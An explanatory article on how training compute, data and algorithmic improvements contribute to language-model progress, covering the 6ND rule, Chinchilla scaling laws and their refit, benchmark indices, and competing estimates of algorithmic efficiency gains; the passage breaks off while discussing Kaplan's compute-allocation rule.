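# Compute concentration at leading AI developers and the sources of gains from larger training runs

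## What do compute, data and algorithms mean in AI training?

Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code after training on very large collections of writing. Their abilities have grown quickly since about 2020, as developers have used more computing power (usually shortened to "compute"), better training methods, and more or better data. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from each. If most of it came from compute, the few companies that can pay for the most chips have an advantage that is hard to overcome with ingenuity, but a smaller developer with good ideas can stay close if methods contributed more.

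"Compute" can refer to the chips a company owns, the chips it uses (its own or rented), or the amount of calculation that goes into training one model. These amounts can be far apart, since a company may rent out much of what it owns and divide the rest among research, customers and several training runs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

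### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. For each position in the training text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

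*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate of the number of operations in training. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change (the "backward pass") takes about twice as many, or four per parameter. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D operations.

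The laboratory DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. This took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, FLOP. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule is rough but good enough for most purposes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a full count of operations for six models and found differences of 10% at most. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones in a passage. This was small for the short passages used in 2020, but it grows with passage length. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for them N must be the number of parameters in use.

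The formula for training compute includes the amount of data, D, so a developer who doubles the training text and keeps the model's size fixed also doubles the compute. Cleaner or more instructive text can produce a better model with the same number of operations, so most studies group improvements in data quality with better methods.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This stage gives the model most of its general knowledge of language and the world, and the best-known scaling formulas describe this stage.

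Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers may train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing a text. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can score, such as mathematics problems or pieces of code, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Because the model has to generate these attempts, the compute needed for this stage depends on much more than the size of a text collection.

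Inference means running the finished model. It needs no backward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, a third as many as in training. Chinchilla would have to process about 4.2 trillion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as training did. Many recent models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, so inference compute affects the quality of their answers as well as the cost of running them.

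### How loss falls with size and data

Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, and a lower loss is better. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in held-out text, then average over many tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to picture. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

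Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and compute grow, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

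with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is a floor. Even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose, so some loss always remains. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text.

Developers can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They traced the difference partly to the earlier experiments' learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the size of the parameter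 adjustments shrinks during training). Those experiments used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it could be.

DeepMind's researchers then tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. This change in method raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%, from 60.0% for Gopher to 67.6% for Chinchilla.

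The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and rounding in the published constants added a further bias. The corrected fit still supports scaling size and data equally, but it changes the loss floor, E, and the implied ratio of tokens to parameters. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which matches neither Chinchilla nor the other two methods in the original paper. The new constants imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

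### What ten times the compute buys

For example, Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which gives a size penalty of 0.083 in the original formula, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a data penalty of 0.163. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. If compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten. The penalties then shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86. The table extends the calculation one step further and repeats it with the corrected constants.

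| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Returns diminish with scale. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07, and the second lowers it by only 0.05 despite requiring ten times as much compute. In this formula, more compute always lowers the loss, but each tenfold increase cuts the part above the floor by only about 29%, so halving that part takes roughly a hundredfold increase.

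The example also shows where the 70 and the 20 come from. A budget is well divided when shifting a little compute from size to data would leave the loss unchanged. In this formula, that happens when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.028 and 0.046 for these two products, which implies that the model should have been trained on far more text. The corrected constants give 0.028 for both.

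The lower rows are less certain. The largest models used to fit the formula had around 16 billion parameters, so a row with 700 billion is a long extrapolation, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of curvature that their formula does not capture. Their runs also used less than one full pass through the available text, so the formula does not cover what happens when developers must repeat data. Losses from different companies are not directly comparable either, because they depend on the test text and on how each developer splits text into tokens.

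*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has a good reason to train a smaller model on more text than the ratio suggests, since every token the model later generates takes 2N operations. The general approach has lasted, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how such formulas are fitted, still treats it as the standard case.

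### Putting better methods on the same scale

Researchers measure improvements in training methods by the compute they save, which lets them compare better methods with more compute. Suppose an old training method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁴. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, because a developer using the old method would need three times the compute to match it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f(C), such that training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP matches training with the old one on C. They write it as a function because a method may save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones. The move from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's does this, though they estimate its gain at less than tenfold across much of the range of compute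 that developers use.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. If a developer uses 10 times the compute and methods that are 3 times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 30. In the Chinchilla example, the loss would then be about 1.84 with the original constants, compared with 1.86 from the extra compute alone.

Test scores can be used instead of loss. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score, and then how much extra compute would match the gain from a later release date or a particular developer's techniques. On their scale, explained in the next part, ten times the compute raises the score by 0.79 points. If newer models scored 0.38 points higher than older ones at equal compute, the newer methods would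 raise scores as much as using 10^(0.38/0.79), or about 3, times the compute.

Nobody measures effective compute directly. Training compute is, at least in principle, a count of operations, but the multiplier is an estimate. It depends on which older method is the baseline and which test or loss defines equal performance, so two careful studies can arrive at different values without either being wrong.

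### Why smooth progress can look like a jump

Loss matters to users only because it affects what a model can do, and test scores do not change in step with loss. Scores range from zero (or the level of guessing) to 100%. They tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, staying flat at first, then rising steeply, then flattening again. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and Mertens and colleagues both build on this pattern.

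Mertens and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. Their data cover the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and exclude models that reason at length before answering. The figure of 0.79 is the rise in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, after a correction for guessing. The gain in percentage points depends on where a model starts. A model at 2% would go to about 4%, one at 10% to about 20%, one at 50% to about 69%, and one at 90% to about 95%. Judging only from the early part of the curve would therefore suggest that compute hardly helps, while judging only from the middle would lead to expecting too much from the next increase.

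Strict marking makes the curve even steeper. Suppose a test gives credit only when all five tokens of an answer are right, and a model's errors are independent. If the model gets each token right 50% of the time, it scores 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Each 20-point gain in per-token accuracy is the same size, but the first raises the score by 14 points and the second by 42.

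This effect was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models' scores on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites another benchmark on which accuracy rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of all-or-nothing measures, and that the same outputs improve smoothly under measures that give partial credit.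 Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks the loss improved while the scores stayed flat.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice exams using a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and still found that performance rose sharply only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Forecasters can therefore predict loss much more easily than the date or the budget at which a model will pass a given test.

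### A single scale for many tests

The S-curve also makes it hard to track progress over several years, because a test is informative only while models are on the steep part of the curve, and good models soon reach the top. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

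*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale. Each benchmark also gets a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the slope multiplied by capability minus difficulty, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once. Models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models' results connect the tests.

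The scores have no natural zero or unit, so a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. The index sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) records. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The scores are calculated without using release dates or training compute, which makes the index useful for studying how compute affects capability, because the calculation doesn't assume a link between them.

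Its main weakness is that one number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better than predicted. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have yet scored well enough on them to show where the steep part of the curve begins.

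## How much of the gain came from more compute?

Compute, shared methods and private techniques all improved in the same years, so a chart of test scores over time doesn't show how much each contributed. Mertens and colleagues compared hundreds of models that differ in size, release date and developer to estimate each one's contribution. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute, and find that better methods matter much more for the performance of small models. Methods account for a larger share in other estimates, and some of the evidence for the 80–90% figure is weaker than it looks.

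### One equation for 809 models

Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as 6ND and fitted one equation to all the models' MMLU-Pro scores:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The compute term adds 0.79 to a model's predicted score for every tenfold increase in compute. The period effect is the same for all models from the same period, and there are three periods, each nine months to a year long. It captures methods that spread across the whole field. The developer effect is the same for all of one company's models, whatever their size or date. It captures private techniques, but also better data and the use of stronger models as teachers. The remainder is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its compute, period and developer.

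At equal compute, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first. The shared methods of the last period therefore raised scores by as much as using about 7.5 times the compute would have (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5).

Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. When factors overlap, the result depends on which one enters the equation first. Some developers build mostly large models, so if compute enters first, part of the developer's effect is counted as compute's. A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, developers alone 20%, and both together 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters first and 30 if it enters second, so its share is 35. Developers add 20 or 10, so their share is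 15, and the two shares add up to 50.

In the real data, compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. In the full sample, these three factors leave 47% unexplained, partly because many of the models are variants of one another. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 211 base models account for 770 entries. Each variant gets the token count of its base model, so variants with identical compute can have quite different scores.

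The 32% describes differences among all models, while the 80–90% concerns only the best model of each period.

### Compute at the frontier

Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period, scoring 30.2% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best of the last period, at 84.6%. By the study's figures, training compute grew 5,000-fold between the two, from about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁷. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

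Compute contributed far more than shared methods because it grew so much. A 5,000-fold increase is 3.7 tenfold steps, and each step adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, for a total of 2.9. For a model that scores 20%, the growth in compute alone would raise the log-odds from −1.39 to 1.53, which is a score of about 82%. Shared methods reduced the compute needed 7.5-fold, which is a large saving by most standards but small next to 5,000. That saving alone would add 0.69 to the log-odds and raise the score to about 33%. The two together would raise it to 90%.

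A percentage share of a score is hard to interpret because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Comparing the change between two models avoids this problem. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute contributed +2.9, shared methods +0.7 and developer effects +0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. On these numbers, compute alone was enough to produce the whole rise. The remainder is negative because Llama 2 70B scored above the equation's prediction and GPT-4.5 scored below it.

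Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis for 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

| | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of the best model's score, first period | 77% | 75% |
| Compute's share of the best model's score, last period | 88% | 73% |
| Compute-equivalent gain from shared methods | 7.5 | 11 |
| Efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles | 41 | 186 |

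Compute is still the largest factor in mathematics, but its share fell slightly, whereas its share on MMLU-Pro rose. Developer effects played a somewhat larger part in mathematics. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers trained specifically for it.

### Differences between developers and between models

The equation compares each major developer with a group of small ones. Microsoft and Nvidia needed about one-sixtieth of the compute that the small developers did for the same score, which is the source of the study's 61-fold figure. DeepSeek's advantage was 2.3-fold. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the coefficients correspond to advantages of roughly 9- to 13-fold, but the standard errors are almost as large as the coefficients. The data therefore can't rule out that these three had no advantage, and the ranking doesn't reliably show who has the best methods at the frontier.

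Data probably contributes a lot to Microsoft's high position. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence on efficiency gains, cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data (text written by other models) can do. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is similar. DistilBERT, an early example in the review, kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. In both cases, the usual count includes the small model's training compute but not that of the larger model that taught it. The saving therefore appears in the equation as the developer's skill, although some of it comes from compute that someone had already used to train the larger model.

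Compute efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. Errors in the compute figures contribute to this gap, and failed experiments, specialised models and fine-tuning for particular tasks may also contribute.

### How reliable are the compute figures?

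OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or the amount of data it trained on. For 16 closed models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe these estimates as substantially uncertain. If GPT-4.5's true training compute were a tenth of the estimate, frontier compute would have grown 500-fold, and its contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. The negative remainder could also result from such an error, because overestimating a model's compute makes the model look inefficient.

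As a check, they ran the analysis again without the 16 models. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%. Frontier compute grows only about 80-fold, and it contributes +1.5 against +0.7 for shared methods. Compute still comes first, but its lead over shared methods falls from about four to one to about two to one. (The split is approximate. The published components add up to 1.2, while the two scores imply a rise of 1.8.)

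Even the 80-fold figure looks too high. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the study's figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion. Epoch AI puts a later version of the same model at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that number, frontier compute would have grown about fivefold and, at the same slope, would contribute only 0.5. The check is therefore much less reassuring than it seems, and the case for 80–90% depends heavily on estimates for closed models that outsiders cannot verify.

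The slope of 0.79 is an average over models of every size. Among the 61 larger models from the major developers, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of only 0.47 in log-odds. If that slope applies at the frontier, the 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise, or about two-thirds, and shared methods contributed 0.8. The slope may be lower partly because of errors in the compute figures, which make the measured slope smaller than the true one, especially when the models span a narrow range of sizes.

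The estimate for shared methods is also unstable. It is 7.5-fold in the full sample, but the same formula gives about 2-fold for all models from the major developers and about 50-fold for their larger ones. All of the full-sample gain also occurs between the first and second periods, with no further improvement in the last. Such an abrupt halt is hard to believe, which is a reason to treat the 7.5 as a rough average.

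Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models appeared, so the headline result mainly describes the generation before them. The results were also similar with differently shaped S-curves and with quarterly instead of yearly periods, and the slope did not change significantly over time.

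### How fast do methods improve?

Other researchers have studied how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of their first and last periods are about 19 months apart.

The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that better methods make parameters and data more effective each year. For example, they treated a model with N parameters as if it had N × e^(a × years), where the rate a is estimated from the data. They fitted this adjusted law to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's perplexity on standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every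 8 months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version gave a wider interval, 2 to 22 months, even though the confidence level was lowered to 90%. That range is equivalent to a fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

Their central rate, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, amounts to a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. No comparison in their data directly shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Their estimate covers only pretraining.

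In 2025 Ho and colleagues used the combined capability scale behind the ECI to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. They assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k is how much capability rises with each unit of ln(compute) and b is the quality of the methods. They found k = 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama family, since Meta trained all the models in a family with the same recipe. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, which raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

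This result depends on twelve models from three families. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one, and the full range is 1- to 50-fold. The Llama 3.1 models have a low k, meaning that extra compute appears to add little capability, so the calculation attributes most of the progress to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures but found no strong reason to drop them.

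Ho and colleagues' numbers also give a rough share for compute. On the scale they used, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3, which leaves a little under half of the gain for compute. Because the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, compute's share could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. One likely reason these results differ from those of Mertens and colleagues is that Ho and colleagues included reasoning models, which set every frontier record in their data after October 2024.

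The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The team combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores, the team picked out the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

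| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, methods shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks, models at the frontier | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Author's best guess, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
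| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach an old score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The last range surrounds MIRI's own best guess, which is 20-fold a year.

Several estimates cluster around three- or fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them: the 2024 figure for pretraining, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold, and an estimate based on the falling price of running open models. They measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck.

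A comparison of two models offers some support for a rate of a few-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Reaching the frontier and catching up

The figures 3 and 60 differ mostly because they reflect two different meanings of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best achievable performance that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute.

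Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because both models being compared exist. To measure frontier progress, researchers need to know how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it. They usually have to extrapolate from smaller models, so their estimates depend on assumptions about the slope.

In a single dataset, Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods added the equivalent of 7.5 times the compute at the frontier. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed to score about 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared methods and developer effects contributed about equally to that fall. When small developers are included, the fall is close to 8,000-fold.

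Catching up is faster because, once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller ones on its outputs and know that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of a single training run. MIRI includes them because later developers do have earlier models to learn from. Both choices are sensible for the questions they address. A government that wants to know when a small group could afford to train a model as capable as today's best needs the catch-up rate. The frontier rate is the better guide to how far the best models would advance if compute stopped growing.

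The apparent importance of better methods also depends on the choice of performance target. In Epoch AI's study of image classifiers, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy target makes methods look unimportant because old models can reach it with modestly more compute. A hard target makes methods look more important because an old model might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, or might never reach it.

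MIRI's estimate probably also overstates catch-up somewhat. At each score, the method selects the model with the least compute, so models whose compute is badly underestimated tend to set the trend. Each line rests on only a few models, and the slopes range from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after its release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores with far less estimated compute, but the field did not make an order of magnitude of progress in that week. Without Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the average drops from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stays at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure.

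The scores also favour newer models. Readers of the analysis pointed out that recent models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks in the index, or trained on their questions. The analysis also uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting but doesn't count the inference compute used to reach it, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is compute moved to inference.

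Even so, the rate for catch-up seems likely to be well above threefold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute. This one pair corresponds to a rate of roughly 40-fold a year, though MIRI chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

Much of this progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web text to filtered, purpose-written and synthetic text, on which they spend billions of dollars. Part of the explanation may also be that some methods save more compute in larger runs. None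 of the estimates in the table can cleanly separate better data from better algorithms.

### When good methods and large budgets go together

A further problem, described by Whitfill (2025) in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, affects nearly every estimate that relies on existing models. Some developers have better methods than others in the same year, but Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper assumes that the efficiency of a model's methods depends only on its date. Developers also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods perform in small experiments. Scale is therefore likely to be correlated with unobserved efficiency, and a regression that includes only scale will misestimate its contribution.

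The error can be in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress in methods. But a developer with much better methods might lead the market without an enormous dataset and see no reason to pay for one. Weaker rivals would then have the larger datasets, data would look less useful than it is, and the regression would overestimate progress in methods.

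Whitfill's evidence tentatively suggests that the rate of progress was overestimated. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent on data (β in the scaling law) is about 0.37, but the 2024 regression put it at about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

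He also ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, setting the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden efficiency was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much developers differ, but they show that a moderate correlation is enough to halve or double the estimate.

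The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' equation remove part of this problem because they account for lasting differences between companies, but not for differences among one company's models. If a company saves its largest runs for its best recipes, compute will look more powerful than it is and the 80–90% figure will be too high. The figure will be too low if companies instead use larger runs to make up for mediocre recipes. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers vary compute or methods themselves, rather than relying on the combinations developers chose.

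## Do better algorithms favour developers with more compute?

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of the kind Whitfill recommends, training small language models with old and new methods on the same data. They concluded that the most important improvements save a much larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. If they are right, some of the gains that other studies attribute to better algorithms come from using more compute, and developers with small budgets have gained less from the past decade's research than the reported averages. The evidence for the direction of this effect is fairly good, but the estimate of its size depends on a very long extrapolation.

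### Known innovations explain little at small scale

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023 came from a regression on published models, which can't identify the innovations responsible. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them with ablations, in which they replaced one modern component with its predecessor, kept everything else the same, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They used a model with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, which is a perplexity of about 200, so these models predicted text very badly by current standards.

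The savings were modest. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation before each layer's calculation instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold saving, and a better way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold saving. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

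Multiplying the savings from individual changes overstates the total gain. The savings between an early design and a modern one multiply to 3.55, but the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient. Over the longer period that includes the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

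The paper also uses rough figures from other studies for three improvements that are hard to test in tiny models: 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with compute

An innovation is scale-independent if the function f(C) introduced earlier is the same at every level of compute, and scale-dependent if it changes. On a log-log chart of loss above the floor against compute, a scale-independent innovation shifts the line sideways, while a scale-dependent one changes its slope.

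Most earlier work assumes a sideways shift, and the concept of effective compute is based on the same assumption. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this simplification among its limitations. Ho and colleagues also made it in their 2025 estimate and left testing it for later work.

To look for a change in slope, Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. In a Transformer, the calculation for each position can draw directly on every earlier token. The researchers trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and took the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9,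 they fitted a power law to each set of results:

- modern Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- early-style Transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The two Transformers improve with compute at almost the same rate, so the design changes made after 2017 seem to help roughly equally at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

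### The cost of Kaplan's rule

The second scale-dependent change was replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' original loss formula was correct, used it to work out the loss that Kaplan's split would produce, and then calculated the least compute that could reach the same loss with the best split.

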